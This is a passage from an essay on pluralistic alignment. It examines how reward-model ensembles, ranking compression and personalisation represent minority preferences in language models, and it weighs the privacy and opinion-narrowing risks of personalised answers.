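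In a second test, GPT-4.1 simulated two groups with shares of 80% and 20%. When the groups differed over whether answers should be friendly or unfriendly, the lowest ratio was 0.50 with the new method and 0.38 with DPO. When they differed over how expert an answer should be, the lowest ratios were 0.14 and 0.13. If the 20% group had the lowest ratio there, it got the kind of answer it preferred only about 3% of the time under either method. The new method's win rates were within a percentage point of DPO's in both cases. The method clearly works on a fixed list of films, but there is little evidence yet that it can give minorities their share of a language model's answers.

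### Several reward models in place of one

Another approach preserves disagreement among annotators by training several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) want the set to be *pairwise calibrated*, meaning that if 70% of annotators prefer y to z, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score y higher. They train the models one at a time, each to correct the remaining error, without needing to know who made which comparison.

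A small set of reward models can be enough, for the same reason that a small poll can be informative. If we drew k annotators at random and copied their preferences, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. In experiments, the trained sets had lower error than the best possible single reward model.

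The developer then trains a separate policy with each reward model. The developer can show users all the policies' answers, combine the answers into one statement, let users pick a policy, or pick a policy at random. Showing several answers seems best for someone with a single question, because they don't have to rely on a lucky draw.

Calibration doesn't guarantee proportional shares, however. A set of policies with two thirds of its weight on ABC and one third on CBA is perfectly calibrated for both populations in the table above. If the first population is the real one, a third of people like B best, and none of the policies would give it to them.

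Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward models with a limited loss of calibration. They define an outlier by how much more often it disagrees with the population than the reward model that disagrees least. By this definition, an ordinary minority's reward model can be an outlier. In a permanent 90/10 split, the majority's reward model disagrees with 10% of people on contested questions and the minority's with 90%, nine times as many. If the developer removes models that disagree more than five times as often as the best one, the whole minority loses its representation. The same would happen to any permanent minority smaller than a sixth of the population.

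*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which kinds of proportionality can survive when a developer condenses many people's rankings into a few. The developer can't always preserve the split on every pair of answers, but can always protect groups that rank the same set of answers above all others. If 40% of people put every wording of z at the top, at least two of five condensed rankings will do so too. This protection suits language models well because the people in a group don't have to agree on how to rank the different wordings.

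### Should everyone share one policy?

All four principles divide a single policy among people who want different things. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should personalise models instead. A model trained on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist, whereas a personalised model could learn that one person wants formal notation and another an intuitive analogy. The groupwise methods described earlier are only partly personalised, because they still give everyone with the same group memberships the same mix of answers.

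Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning minority users gain and nobody loses. That is true only if the model recognises users' preferences reliably. Suppose it gives the wrong answer to a tenth of each group in the 60/40 split. The minority's average utility rises from 0 to 0.9, but the majority's falls from 1 to 0.9. This still seems to me a good trade on any of the four principles except strict majority rule. The developer could reduce the majority's loss by departing from the default only when it has good evidence about the user.

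Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. LaMP mostly tests whether a model can predict what a user chose or imitate what they wrote, so these gains are weaker evidence that people are better off with personalised answers to questions about religion or politics.

On those questions, the main worry is that people will hear only what they already believe. A recommender system selects articles, but a language model also summarises and interprets them, so it could narrow a person's information more thoroughly. It might also keep people's values from developing, because it removes the friction that makes them reconsider. Gârbacea proposes requiring some diversity of viewpoints and respecting users' own wish not to live in a bubble. This works for users who have that wish, but for others the developer has to choose between respecting their preferences and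 broadening them.

A shared policy narrows opinion too. Gârbacea cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which extensive use of language models was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. So the risk of narrowing isn't a decisive reason to keep one policy for everyone.

Privacy and manipulation are harder problems. To serve a religious minority well, a model has to learn or infer which users belong to it, and that information would also help someone who wanted to persuade or persecute them. Personalisation may therefore be most dangerous for the people it could help most. Letting users state, inspect and delete their preferences reduces the danger, but it won't stop a model from inferring a person's religion from ordinary conversation.

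Some questions also need one answer for everyone. Gârbacea would allow tone, format and level of expertise to be personalised freely, and responses on value-laden topics to be personalised with safeguards, but would keep the same standards for everyone on factual accuracy, safety and harm to other people. For example, if each owner of a self-driving car could choose whom it spares, pedestrians would bear the consequences of a choice they had no part in. A rule for moderating a public forum can't vary by reader either.

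Singer's argument for an equal say and the permanent minority's complaint both apply again in these cases. People also disagree about which cases these are. Some will regard an answer about abortion or blasphemy as a personal matter, while others will see it as harm to third parties. Gârbacea suggests settling the limits through open deliberation that people can contest, as legal systems do. But if the deliberation ends in disagreement, someone has to choose a rule for deciding, and the permanent minority may lose that vote too.
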